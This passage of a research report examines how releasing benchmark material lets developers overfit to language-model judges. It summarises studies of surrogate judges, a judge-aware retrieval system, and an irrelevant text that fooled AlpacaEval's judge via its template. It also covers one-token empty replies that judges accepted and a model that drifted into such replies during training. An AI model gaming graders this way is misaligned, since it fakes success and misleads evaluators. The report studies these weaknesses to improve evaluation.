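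Unlike labels recovered by random guessing, this knowledge carries over to new queries that the same judge grades. The Ladder doesn't prevent this, because a six-point rise is a clear improvement that the leaderboard would report. The rule stops participants from fitting accidents of the test set, but it doesn't distinguish lasting score gains due to better answers from those due to the judge's consistent errors, b in the earlier model J = q + b.

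### 10,000 scores on 100 ARC tasks

The organisers of the ARC Prize worried that repeated feedback in their competition could lead to overfitting on the hidden tasks. In ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. A program checks whether the answer matches the correct grid exactly, so there is no judge to overfit.

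Four competitions between 2020 and 2024 used the same 100 private tasks for their leaderboards. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) estimates that participants received on the order of 10,000 scores on these tasks, and describes "a significant risk of overfitting" because each score could reveal a tiny amount of information about them. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) explains that participants never saw the tasks, but could infer something about them by seeing which changes to their programs raised the score.

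*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) takes the 10,000 scores as a sign that ARC is now overfit. That goes further than the organisers, who described a risk but did not measure an effect. Some of their own figures suggest that the effect was small. The winning program of 2024 solved 53.5% of the private tasks and 56% of a separate "semi-private" set of 100 tasks, which the organisers introduced that year and did not use for the competition's leaderboard. The 2020 winner scored 20% on the private set and 17% on the semi-private one. With only 100 tasks in each set, differences of three points could easily be chance, and the organisers suspected that their sets differed in difficulty. Still, if leaked information had accounted for much of a program's score, the program should have done clearly worse on the semi-private set.

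For ARC-AGI-2, the organisers split the hidden tasks into two sets of 120. Participants see their score on the semi-private set after each submission, but the final ranking is based on the private set, whose scores stay hidden until the competition closes. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard*, a 2017 paper on such attacks, had already recommended that a final evaluation use only items on which participants have never received a score. The 2025 competition drew 15,154 entries, so the semi-private set may have had as much exposure in one year as the old private set had in five. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, a paper from November 2026, reports only a semi-private score for its system because private scores were not yet available.

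Cioppa, Blua and colleagues (2026) cite the ARC case in their advice on running a new challenge, in *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging*. They warn that returning even a single number after each submission makes a private test set less trustworthy over time.

Splitting the tasks into public and private sets does not prevent every kind of overfitting. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's colour names while solving a task, though the prompt contained only numbers and never mentioned ARC. The paper concludes that the model's training data included a good deal of ARC material, and that models can overfit when the public and private tasks are too similar. If a benchmark uses the same judge to grade both sets, answers that exploit the judge's errors will also score too high on both.

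### Counting the information in a score file

A one-time release could reveal more about a judge if the scores are more detailed. One way to measure this is in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If a judge passes or fails a model's answers to 500 queries, the number of passes can take 501 values, so the aggregate score carries at most log₂ 501 bits, or about 9. Publishing all 500 verdicts could reveal up to 500 bits.

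| Published for 500 pass-or-fail queries | One model | 20 models |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate scores | up to 9 bits | up to 180 bits |
| Judge scores | up to 500 bits | up to 10,000 bits |

Publishing the judge scores of 20 models with the queries and generations gives developers 10,000 labelled examples. A developer who could get only aggregate scores would need more than 1,100 submissions to receive as many bits, though the developer could choose what those submissions tested. The difference can be even larger when a judge grades each part of an answer. On GDP.pdf, which has 1,275 criteria for 100 tasks, the verdicts on the criteria carry up to 1,275 bits for one attempt at every task, while the count of fully correct answers carries less than 7.

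The scores reveal much less useful information than these upper limits. Most verdicts only confirm that a good answer is good or a bad one bad, which a developer with a competent judge already knows. If the developer's own judge agrees with the private judge on 90% of the 10,000 answers, only 1,000 show a difference between the two. Some of those differences are random and would disappear if the private judge graded the same answers again.

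On the other hand, the examples closely match the developer's purpose, because the surrogate judge only has to work on the 500 queries in the benchmark, and it has 20 graded answers to each.

Published scores reveal less about how the judge would score answers unlike the published ones. The 20 models may all be weaker than the one the developer is building, or their answers may not include the tricks that would emerge in training. A surrogate could match the private judge on all the published answers and still score new ones differently.

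### How closely can a model imitate a judge?

The Prometheus models, one of which chose translations in an experiment described earlier, are open judges trained on the output of stronger models. In *M-Prometheus*, Pombal, Yoon and colleagues (2025) built a multilingual series of models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They started from English training data written by GPT-4 and added about 180,000 examples from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude wrote answers of different quality, with a grade and a written assessment for each.

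The largest M-Prometheus model was more accurate than GPT-4o on a multilingual test for judges (77% against 72%) but less accurate on an English one (80% against 86%). The Qwen model it was built on scored 82% on the English test before this training. Training helped much more with grading literary translation, where the correlation with human rankings rose from 0.31 to 0.48. A capable language model is thus a fair judge without such training, and learning from another model's grades mainly helps with tasks it handles badly. These results compare judges with correct or human verdicts, so they don't show how closely M-Prometheus's grades match those of the models that supplied its training data.

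*How2Everything* comes closer to measuring that. Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark in which models write step-by-step instructions and a judge looks for any mistake serious enough to make the instructions fail. GPT-5 graded 73,000 answers from 14 models, and the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter surrogate on the results. On 200 separate examples, the surrogate agreed with GPT-5 90.5% of the time. It agreed with the majority of three human raters 80.5% of the time, compared with 83% for GPT-5.

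The researchers then trained three models to get high scores from the surrogate and also rewarded them for keeping their answers to a suitable length. The models' benchmark scores rose by 10 to 13 points, and the gains persisted when GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the answers instead. A surrogate can therefore help a developer raise the original judge's scores. The gains under Gemini suggest that at least part of the improvement was real, although Gemini may share some of GPT-5's errors. Without the length reward, the answers grew to as much as 1.5 times the length of the reference, and the surrogate's scores rose sharply. Chang and colleagues attribute this to the models exploiting the judge's bias toward long answers.

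This surrogate had more to learn from than a typical score file would offer. The researchers collected seven times as many labels as the 10,000 in the example, and GPT-5 had to list the mistakes it found as well as give a verdict. Surrogates trained on less data imitate the judge less closely. *JudgeStealer* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with small surrogates trained on up to about 2,000 grades from judges such as GPT-5.4. When those grades were a random sample, the surrogates came within one point of the judge on a ten-point scale for 35% to 62% of answers. The highest share in any of the experiments was 73%.

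A strong model may need only a few examples to learn how strict another grader is. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) studied automatic judges that grade how relevant a document is to a search topic. Giving the judges 16 human grades per topic raised their agreement with the human graders by 0.10 to 0.17, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. More than half of the gain came from the first four grades, one example of each possible grade, probably because written guidelines leave the boundaries between grades unclear and a few examples clarify them. The same should hold for a private judge with a published rubric, though the graders in this study were people.

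Knowing how strict a judge is doesn't help a developer choose between two answers, though. The developer has to learn which kinds of answer the judge overrates, and a surrogate's high rate of agreement with the judge doesn't show that the surrogate has learned this.

### What the score file adds

Nobody appears to have measured how much a system gains when its developers train on a benchmark's released judge scores. Chang and colleagues collected their own labels for the purpose, and *JudgeStealer* measured agreement with the judge but did not train a system to exploit it. A direct test would give two teams the same queries, reference answers and generations, but give only one team the judge scores. Both teams would tune a system, and the private judge and human raters would then grade the results. The scores would have helped overfitting if the team with the scores improved more than the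 other team in the private judge's grades but not in the human raters' grades.

In the earlier example of choosing the best of 16 answers, the private judge overrated the chosen answers by 0.24 if the developer used another judge to choose them and by 0.40 if the developer used the private judge itself. As a rough estimate, the score file could therefore add at most 0.16 to the overrating. It would add about half of that if it raised the correlation between the two judges' errors from 0.6 to 0.8.

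The value of a score file also depends on whether developers can use the judge themselves. If the judge is a commercial model with a published prompt and rubric, they can recreate the file cheaply. Chang and colleagues put the cost of grading 7,000 answers with GPT-5 at about $15, and at that rate, 10,000 would cost a little over $20. If the judge is private and accepts no submissions, the file may be the only source of its verdicts on individual answers.

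Withholding a static score file thus prevents developers from training a surrogate on those scores, but it doesn't stop them from learning through repeated feedback. If the maker keeps the file private but scores every new submission, developers can still gradually work out which outputs the judge scores highly by comparing their aggregate scores. To limit that, the maker has to restrict how often developers can submit or how much information each reported score reveals.

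## Do the released queries, references and prompts give away more than the scores?

Keeping the judge scores private achieves little if the rest of the release already shows developers how to get a high grade. Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing this directly in *Insider Knowledge*, where they gave one system increasing knowledge of its own evaluation and recorded how much its scores rose.

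### Grading reports by their nuggets

The experiment concerns retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches a collection of documents and a language model writes an answer from the results. Here the answer is a report whose sentences cite their sources. Assessors decide in advance which facts, called nuggets, a good report must contain. In this case, each nugget is a question with a list of correct answers. For a request about lawsuits over the weedkiller Roundup, one nugget is the question of how much a court ordered Bayer to pay Dewayne Johnson.

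*Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues, 2024) traces the method to a 2003 question-answering task at TREC, the Text REtrieval Conference, which evaluates search systems every year. Pradeep and colleagues now have language models write the nuggets. A language model could easily guess nuggets that another model had helped to write, so Dietz and colleagues looked for nuggets written without one. They found them in a 2024 TREC task called NeuCLIR, which has 19 report requests and ten million documents in Chinese, Russian and Persian. Human assessors had read the relevant documents and written 10 to 20 nuggets for a typical request.

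The judge, Auto-ARGUE, runs the open model Llama 3.3 70B with a fixed set of prompts. It checks whether each sentence of a report covers a nugget and whether the cited document supports the sentence. Four measures come out of these checks:

nugget recall = nuggets covered / all nuggets

nugget density = nuggets covered / sentences

relevant sentences = sentences that cover a nugget / all sentences

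citation support = citations that support their sentence / all citations

Dietz and colleagues built Crucible, a system that works much like its judge. It retrieves documents for a request, writes its own nuggets from them, extracts sentences that answer those nuggets and assembles the best into a report. The basic version uses neither the judge's prompts nor the assessors' nuggets.

### Three levels of knowledge

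| What the developers know | What they change | Effect on the judge's scores |
|---|---|---|
| How the evaluation works | They design the system around nuggets and citations | 16% to 100% above a comparable system, depending on the measure |
| The judge's prompts | They drop citations that fail the judge's own check | Citation support rises by 18% to 20% |
| The assessors' nuggets | They replace the system's nuggets with the assessors' | Nugget recall rises by 44% to 59% |
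| Both prompts and nuggets | They make both changes | 0.97 to 0.99 on all four measures |

The percentages are relative, so a rise of 20% would take a score of 0.75 to 0.90.

The least reliable result is the one on the effect of knowing how the evaluation works. It comes from comparing Crucible with Ginger, a system that also builds its answers around nuggets but was meant for a different TREC task. The two differ in many ways besides what their designers knew about the evaluation, and Crucible may just be the better system for this task.

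The other results come from changing a single system. Crucible uses the judge's prompts to check its own candidate sentences and discards those that fail. When it also requires the extracted passage to cover the intended nugget, citation support rises by 24% to 33%. Nugget density rises by 11% to 140%, depending on the length of the report. Recall mostly falls, because a filter can only remove sentences. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) found a similar inflation when search systems used a judge to reorder their results before the same judge graded them.

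Crucible and its judge both ran on Llama 3.3 70B, so a sentence that passes a check inside Crucible will nearly always pass when the judge repeats the check, apart from random variation. Developers who knew the prompts but had to run them on another model would presumably gain less, but the experiment doesn't show how much less.

With the nuggets, Crucible could also search the documents for exactly the facts the assessors considered important, without having to infer them. Any judge that used the same nuggets would give higher scores for this, whatever the judge's prompts or model.

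### Were the reports any better?

Dietz and colleagues do not regard the near-perfect scores as real achievements, but their evidence on quality is thin. They compared two reports on the Roundup request, one from basic Crucible and one from the version with both the prompts and the nuggets, and disagreed about which contained more relevant facts. The basic report had a wide range of figures on pending cases, lost cases and settlements. The other named the parties more clearly, and one member of the team found its citations more faithful. The team recommends that future systems adopt the citation filter.

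In the earlier model J = q + b, the filter raises both q and b. If the judge's check is mostly right, dropping the citations that fail it makes a report more trustworthy, but the filter also keeps every citation that the check wrongly accepts. Neither a score of 0.99 nor one pair of reports read by the people who built the system is enough to determine how much q and b each contributed to the rise.

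### The follow-up at TREC 2025

The team then entered Crucible in TREC 2025, where the requests were new and the assessors' nuggets were secret. One of the tasks, RAGTIME, used Auto-ARGUE as its judge. According to the team's report, *HLTCOE Evaluation Team at TREC 2025* (Dietz, Li and colleagues), the version without the judge's citation check scored 0.778 on support, about the same as the median entry's 0.772. The versions with the check scored between 0.88 and 0.97. (*Insider Knowledge* gives the rise as 0.83 to 0.99.)

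Crucible did no better than other entries on nugget coverage. Its versions scored between 0.27 and 0.35, and the median was 0.33. Anyone with the prompts can check citations before submitting a report, but checking coverage requires the hidden nuggets. The prompts therefore gave the team a large advantage on citations but no visible one on coverage.

Human assessors rated the citations of two versions of Crucible in another TREC 2025 task. They gave the first a precision of 0.69 and the second, which extracted sentences without seeing the expected answer, 0.80. In RAGTIME, Auto-ARGUE had scored the corresponding versions at 0.91 and 0.92. After both versions had filtered their citations with the judge's own check, the judge's scores were nearly equal, but the human ratings still differed. The comparison is only suggestive because the two tasks had different requests and documents. The assessors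 also rated no version without the filter, so their ratings don't show how much it improved the citations.

The follow-up also shows that published references can help a system match references that are still hidden. The team used the released nuggets from 2024 to train a classifier to recognise the sort of question a human assessor would write. Coverage on the new requests was 0.27 when Crucible used the nuggets that came up in the most documents, and 0.33 when the classifier chose them. Part of this may be a real improvement, since assessors' questions are presumably a fair guide to what readers want. Either way, if a benchmark keeps publishing its old references, developers can learn from them what its makers look for, even if the queries change every year.

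Training on one set of rubrics can also raise scores on another. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on about 12,500 medical questions with rubrics, then tested it on HealthBench, whose questions and rubrics were not used in training. With the stronger training judge, the HealthBench score was still rising when training ended, at 0.316. With the weaker judge, it peaked at 0.293 and then lost a quarter of its gain. In the run with the stronger judge, however, judges without a rubric preferred the model as it was before training. A rising score on an unfamiliar rubric benchmark may therefore partly reflect skill at satisfying rubrics.

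A system that predicts assessors' questions well does not necessarily answer them well. In a TREC 2025 task on fact-checking news, systems submitted reports as well as questions that a reader should investigate. A question earned one point if it was very similar to one of the assessors' own and half a point if it was similar. Dietz and colleagues' best set of questions averaged 0.62, slightly above the median of 0.57, but they found no strong correlation between how well they predicted the questions on a topic and how well their report on it scored.

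### From nuggets to reference answers

A judge uses a reference answer in the same way as a list of nuggets. A release that includes the references therefore gives every developer what Crucible's best-scoring version had. The parallel is closest for benchmarks with long answers and itemised rubrics, where a developer can make sure an answer covers each point.

The parallel is weaker for most models on a leaderboard because they normally receive only the query, whereas Crucible could look up the nuggets for a request while writing the report. Developers of a leaderboard model would have to train it on the references or use them to choose among versions of the model, and *Insider Knowledge* tested neither. The experiment also simulates an extreme case, in which the system has every nugget exactly as the assessors wrote it. The release can't affect scores that the benchmark's makers collected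 beforehand, since the references can only help later models.

For a question with one short answer, the reference is the whole answer, so a model only has to memorise it. Nuggets give away less, because a system that has memorised them still has to find documents that support what it writes.

Developers can also use published references honestly, to build a better training signal, which may improve the model as well as its score. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of automatic graders in training, reports that models trained with rubrics scored 35.9 on HealthBench when the rubric writers had reference answers and 32.0 when they did not.

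Dietz and colleagues conclude that releasing prompts and nuggets carries significant risk, and recommend blinded platforms, which evaluate a system without showing its developers the test material. To limit memorisation, Farzi, Hagen and colleagues (2026) delay the release of human judgments and rankings in *Auto-Judge*, a judge benchmark built on TREC data.

### What the queries reveal on their own

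Developers can learn which topics and styles to train for from queries alone, even without references. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) measured this with data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two models. The researchers fine-tuned the same model, varying only the amount of Arena data in the training mix, and tested each version on ArenaHard, 500 queries from the same source. The model won 23.5% of its comparisons with Llama 3.1 8B when trained with no Arena data, 42.7% with a moderate amount and 49.9% with the most.

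The researchers conclude that the gains don't carry over to other kinds of tests. The training data resembled the test queries, so keeping those queries private would not have prevented the gains if similar ones were available. A win rate from an automatic judge can't show how much of the rise came from better answers to Arena-style questions and how much from a style the judge overrates.

### An uninformative answer that topped the leaderboard

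A result from AlpacaEval 2.0 separates the value of the queries from the value of access to the judge. The benchmark has 805 queries. A GPT-4 judge compares each answer with one from a reference model, and the main score is the share of comparisons a model wins, adjusted for the judge's bias toward long answers. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) answered every query with the same text, which was unrelated to any of them. It scored 86.5%, compared with 57.5% for the best verified system at the time.

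Zheng and colleagues treated the 805 queries as private and developed the text without them. But they knew the judge's template, the prompt into which the benchmark inserts a query and the two answers, and they could send the judge as many requests as they liked. Texts that simply contained an instruction to prefer them won less than 1% of the time. The successful text exploited the template's layout to confuse the judge about what it was comparing. The researchers wrote the first version by hand, then improved it by trying small changes on other, public queries and keeping those that the judge favoured.

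They repeated the experiment with two open models as judges, and this time also measured what the test queries would add:

| Judge | Handwritten text | After a search using the judge's feedback | After a search that also used the test queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 76.8% | 86.5% | not reported |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.4% | 95.1% | 99.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.9% | 95.4% | 99.8% |

Feedback from the judge accounted for nearly all of the gain with the Llama models. The test queries added only about four points, but there was little room for improvement above 95%. Scores started lower without the length adjustment, and there the queries added 7 points with the larger judge and 13 with the smaller one.

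The table also suggests that the judge model is the part of a judge configuration that matters most. The handwritten text did very well with GPT-4 but failed almost completely with the Llama judges, so knowing the template was not enough to fool a different model. When Zheng and colleagues kept the smaller Llama judge but ran their search on reworded copies of the template, their text still had a 92.1% win rate with the official wording. Benchmark makers who hide the exact prompt but name a judge model that anyone can use would have little protection against this attack.

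Nobody who read the answers would mistake such a submission for a good system. Publishing the generations therefore protects against crude manipulation, but much less against a system whose answers are merely longer or more confident than they should be.

### Do newer judges have the same weaknesses?

The GPT-4 judge dates from 2023, and AlpacaEval gives it no correct answer to check against. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied judges that do have the reference answer, which should make an empty reply easy to reject. They discovered by accident that such a judge can still accept one. A model they were training stopped solving problems and began writing a few stock words, because the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept marking them correct.

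They then tried ten replies with no content, such as a single punctuation mark, on five sets of questions. The table shows the share that each judge accepted as correct.

| Judge | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

The commercial models did much better on average but still did poorly on some kinds of questions. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted 0.7% of the empty replies on questions from mixed subjects and 28.2% on competition mathematics. The same ten replies worked on judges from several companies, so a developer could have used them without knowing which judge a benchmark used.

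Developers can fix a known weakness of this kind. Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 examples of contentless openings, marked as wrong, to the training data of a small judge. Its acceptance rate for such replies fell to 0.1% on average, and it agreed with human graders as closely as GPT-4o did. Removing the question from the prompt also helped. When Qwen2.5-72B saw only the reply and the reference answer, its acceptance rate for empty replies on school mathematics fell from 87.6% to zero. Neither change would necessarily help against a trick that nobody has found yet.

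Later studies find milder weaknesses that many judges share. In *Turning Bias into Bugs* (2026), every judge tested favoured longer answers and italics, though answers tuned to one judge transferred better in some directions than in others. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* (2026) reports that images manipulated to fool small open judges also got inflated scores from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Liu and colleagues point out that the trained model described earlier, whose manipulative answers did so well on Arena-Hard-V2, was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that found a pattern effective against the much stronger GPT-4.1.

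Judges make fewer mistakes than they used to. On medical rubrics, Mahmoud and colleagues compared several judges with the majority verdict of three stronger ones. GPT-4o-mini wrongly gave credit on 10.3% of criteria and GPT-5 on 4.4%. Both gave undeserved credit, which a developer can exploit, more often than they withheld deserved credit. *Checking the Checkers* reports that judges still differ widely on hard cases. The accuracy of 18 judges ranged from 56% to 85% on the more difficult half of a set of disputed rubric items, where guessing would give 50%.

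The most recent judges in these studies are already a generation or more behind the best current models, which may have fewer weaknesses.

### Ranking the parts of a release

These experiments use different systems, judges and measures, so the order below is a matter of judgement. It assumes a common kind of release, in which the judge is a commercial model that anyone can use.

| Part, from most to least helpful | What a developer gains from it | Main evidence |
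|---|---|---|
| Reference answers or rubrics | A target shared by every judge that uses them | Nugget recall up 44% to 59% |
| Judge configuration | As many grades from the judge as the developer will pay for | Citation support up 18% to 20%; an uninformative text at 86.5% |
| Queries | Topics and styles to train for | Win rate up from 23.5% to 49.9% with similar queries |
| Judge scores | A fixed sample of the judge's grades | No direct test; running the judge yields the same information |
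| Generations | Answers to imitate | No direct test |
| Aggregate scores | The names of the models worth imitating | No direct test |

A maker who publishes the references and a usable judge, and holds back only the scores, is guarding one of the less valuable parts.

References rank first because they raise scores the most, but much of that rise doesn't depend on one judge's peculiarities. A benchmark maker who cares only about overfitting to the judge, and accepts that developers will aim at the references, should rank the judge configuration first. Queries rank below the judge configuration mainly because they brought only a small gain in the experiments with the Llama judges. The gain in *The Leaderboard Illusion* was larger, but the training data there included more than bare queries, and some of the gain may have been real improvement.

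If the judge is private and accepts no requests, the score file moves up to second place, behind the references, because developers can't generate their own grades. If the makers also keep the references private, the score file matters even more. Developers can then infer what the references contain from the answers that passed, which probably include the required facts, and the answers that failed, which probably lack at least one.

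When a maker publishes generations together with aggregate scores, developers can partly infer the missing judge scores. Suppose model A passes 80% of the queries and model B independently passes 50%. The judge will give them different verdicts on half of the queries, and A will be the one that passes on 80% of those. A developer who always treats A's answer as the better one will therefore usually be right, without seeing any judge scores. Such labels are good enough to train a model to write like A, but they are much less useful for finding the judge's errors, because they are wrong exactly where the judge preferred the weaker model's answer.

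## Does secrecy about scoring reduce gaming, or favour those with inside access?

Keeping a scoring rule secret to prevent gaming is an old idea. In 1830 the philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued that civil service candidates should not know which parts of the syllabus the examination would cover, so that they would have to study all of it. Economists and computer scientists have since worked out when such secrecy helps. In their models, they assume that no candidate can get inside information from the examiners, and even then the results support hiding much less than the makers of private judges usually hide.

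### A public lottery

*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) studies decision-makers, such as universities, that accept or reject people based on a score. The university announces its rule, and applicants then decide whether to pay to raise their scores, for instance through test preparation. Raising a score does not make an applicant better qualified.

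In one of their examples, scores run from 1 to 100, and applicants with at least 50 are qualified. Acceptance is worth 1 unit of effort to an applicant, and each extra point takes 1/3 of a unit, so adding one or two points is worthwhile but adding three is not. If the pass mark is 50, unqualified applicants with 48 or 49 points will raise their scores enough to get in. A pass mark of 52 keeps them out, but qualified applicants with 50 and 51 points then have to use 2/3 and 1/3 of a unit to get in. With one applicant at each score, the pass mark of 52 leads to no wrong decisions but wastes 1 unit of effort.

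A lottery wastes less than a fixed pass mark. Suppose the university accepts applicants with 49 points a third of the time, those with 50 two thirds of the time and those with more every time. An extra point then raises the chance of acceptance by at most 1/3, which is no more than the point costs, so nobody buys any. The university makes 2/3 of a mistake on average, 1/3 each for the applicants with 49 and 50 points. If a mistake counts as 1, the loss is 2/3 under the lottery and 1 under the fixed pass mark. Braverman and Garg prove that, for a broad class of cost functions, the best lottery gives applicants no reason to manipulate their scores.

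The odds in this lottery are public, and only the draw is secret. A benchmark's makers could similarly publish several judges and draw one at random after developers have submitted their systems. Keeping a single judge private is plain secrecy, which Braverman and Garg consider impractical because information about a rule leaks over time and people increasingly expect such rules to be open.

The university also has to stick to the lottery. Once nobody buys points, it would make fewer mistakes by dropping the lottery and accepting everyone with at least 50, but applicants who expect this will start buying points again. Braverman and Garg therefore also consider making the scores themselves noisier, which a university can't undo so easily. In some of their examples, noise makes the decisions more accurate and fairer between groups for whom gaming costs different amounts.

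### Hiding the weights

Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, study an employer who pays a worker for performance on two tasks. The employer wants both done well, but only the worker knows which is easier for them. If the employer pays equally for both, the worker does only the easier one. They prove that if pay rises in proportion to performance, no menu of published payment rates can get both kinds of worker to put effort into both tasks. The employer can get both kinds to do so by announcing two possible sets of rates, tossing a coin to choose between them, and revealing the result only after the worker has finished.

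The same reasoning applies to a developer and a benchmark with two measures, say accuracy and clarity. Suppose a unit of effort on clarity costs this developer λ = 1.5 times as much as a unit on accuracy. With effort e₁ on accuracy and e₂ on clarity, the developer's total cost is ½(e₁ + λe₂)². If the weights are public and equal, each unit of effort on either measure earns a reward of 5. If they are hidden, a coin toss decides which measure counts, and each unit of effort earns β = 10 on that measure and nothing on the other, so the average reward is still 5.

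For hidden weights, the formulas in the paper then reduce to

e₁ + λe₂ = β / (1 + λ)

e₁ − e₂ = ln λ / (rβ)

where r is the developer's risk aversion, or how strongly it prefers a certain reward to a gamble with the same average. The formulas hold as long as both efforts come out positive. The first line equals 4 here. With r = 0.1, the gap in the second line is 0.41, which gives efforts of 1.84 and 1.44.

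| Weights | Risk aversion r | Effort on accuracy | Effort on clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public and equal | Any | 5.00 | 0 |
| Hidden | 0.1 | 1.84 | 1.44 |
| Hidden | 0.02 | 2.82 | 0.79 |
| Hidden | 0.01 | 4.01 | 0 |

A developer who works only on accuracy gets nothing if the coin toss selects clarity. The more the developer dislikes that risk, the more evenly it spreads its effort. With r = 0.01, the developer hardly minds the risk, and hiding the weights no longer helps.

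Hiding the weights also reduces total effort, from 5 to about 3.3 in the second row. At these rewards, the benchmark's makers benefit from hiding them only if they value a unit of progress on the weaker measure at least 2.2 times as much as a unit on the stronger one.

Ederer and colleagues find that public rates are better if the employer knows which task is easier for the worker, if the worker finds both equally easy, if the worker dislikes risk too little, or if the employer cares too little about balance between the tasks. If the employer does care enough about balance, hidden rates are better when the worker only slightly prefers one task, or when performance is easy to measure precisely and the worker strongly dislikes risk.

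Developers probably know better than a benchmark's makers which scores they can raise with little effort. It is less clear whether they dislike risk. A company that releases one major model a year may fear a bad result, but a company that gets attention only for first place may prefer to gamble. A company that can test many versions in private and publish the best faces little risk.

Fixed weights also don't stay hidden for long. If a developer measures its system at 80 on accuracy and 60 on clarity, and receives an aggregate score of 74 from the benchmark, it can calculate that accuracy counts for 70%. A language-model judge is harder to reconstruct than two weights, but developers can learn about it from repeated scores in much the same way.

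### When a public rule works better

Braverman and Garg's lottery works by making extra points not worth the effort. If applicants earned those points by learning the material, the same lottery would discourage learning. With a public pass mark of 50, the applicants with 48 and 49 points would study until they qualified, which would take effort of 2/3 and 1/3 respectively. Under the lottery they would not study, and the university would have two fewer qualified applicants. Braverman and Garg leave this kind of effort to other researchers.

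Ederer and colleagues' model has a similar exception. If a benchmark's makers know that clarity takes 1.5 times as much effort to improve, they can publish a weight for clarity that is 1.5 times as high. The developer then gains nothing by neglecting clarity, and nobody bears the risk of a coin toss.

In the earlier model J = q + b, publishing the scoring rule is a good idea when the easiest way to raise the judge score J is to raise the quality q. This can be true for one part of a judge configuration and not for another. A developer who uses the judge's own check to remove unsupported citations probably makes a report more trustworthy. But in an experiment described earlier, a rubric that mostly rewarded extra content led to longer and less accurate medical answers.

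### Private benchmarks in a simulated market

Researchers can rarely isolate the effect of secrecy on real benchmarks, because nobody runs the same market twice with different rules. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market instead. Six fictional AI companies compete for 51 groups of customers over 40 monthly rounds, while investors, a regulator and a news outlet react to events. Plans for the companies, investors and regulator come from language models in some runs and from fixed rules in others.

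Each company's model has six abilities: reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and agentic work. A benchmark score is a weighted average of these abilities plus some noise. Customers' satisfaction depends on the same abilities, weighted by what the customers need. The main result is the gap

gap = published score − satisfaction of the customers whose needs best match the benchmark

and a large positive gap means that the benchmark promises more than customers get. The researchers compared five disclosure conditions for 13 benchmarks:

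| Condition | How the benchmarks work |
|---|---|
| All public | Scores use the public weights and appear every round |
| Mixed | Eight benchmarks are public, three partly private and two private |
| All partly private | Scores come from a held-out 30% of the items, with slightly different weights, and appear every third round |
| All private | Scores come entirely from held-out items, with weights further from the public ones, and appear every third round |
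| Control | Scores are delayed like private ones but use the public weights |

When language models made the plans, going from all public to all private reduced the size of the gap on ten benchmarks and increased it on instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning, where it grew in all ten runs. In the control condition, each benchmark's gap grew in 40% to 70% of runs, about what chance would produce, so the delay does not explain the pattern.

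The different weights raise the score even though customers are using the same model. The clinical benchmark puts 65% of its weight on knowledge, but the companies' models are better at reasoning, which the benchmarks as a whole reward more. The private version moves some of the weight from knowledge to reasoning. Suppose a model has 0.6 in knowledge and 0.8 in reasoning, and nothing else counts. It scores 0.67 with weights of 65% and 35%, and 0.70 with equal weights.

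Dave and colleagues also checked whether private scoring changed what the companies built, and in the runs with fixed rules it mostly didn't. Between 93% and 96% of the change in the gap came from applying different weights to the same abilities, and on 11 of the 13 benchmarks they could detect no effect from changes in the abilities themselves. So where the gap shrank, it was mainly because the private weights gave the companies less credit, not because the companies had stopped gaming the benchmark.

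This result follows largely from how the researchers modelled privacy. They wrote the private weights by hand, and other weights would have moved the credit elsewhere. The result also depends on the choice of benchmarks. When the market started with a test of specialist knowledge, the gaps for clinical and legal reasoning never grew in the runs with fixed rules, though the gap for instruction following always did. If the gaps were measured against the needs of safety-minded customers alone, those for four of the 13 benchmarks would switch from growing to shrinking or the reverse.

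The simulation has no judge and no answers, so it doesn't directly test the effect of withholding judge scores. It also doesn't compare known weights with unknown ones, because even in the all-public condition the companies start with a rough estimate of the weights and refine it from their scores. The researchers didn't instruct any company to target the private weights. They present their results as hypotheses for others to test on real leaderboards.

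The clinical example is still a practical warning for benchmark makers. If a private judge weights the parts of an answer differently from the published rubric, scores can change for reasons unrelated to gaming, and outsiders will find it hard to tell that this has happened.

### Private testing at Chatbot Arena

Hidden weights encourage balanced effort only if developers must keep the score they get. Some developers didn't have to on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, companies could test unreleased models on the site under aliases and then choose which one to release and have ranked. Between January and March 2025, the researchers counted 27 private models from Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google, but found none from academic labs. Most of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its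 own models on the leaderboard.

They tried private testing themselves to see how much it helps. Two identical copies of one small model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The margin of error was about 20 points, so chance could easily explain the difference. A company that tests often can still benefit from chance, because with that margin of error the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 20 points too high. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The paper also simulates the gain from private testing, but gives inconsistent figures of about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another.

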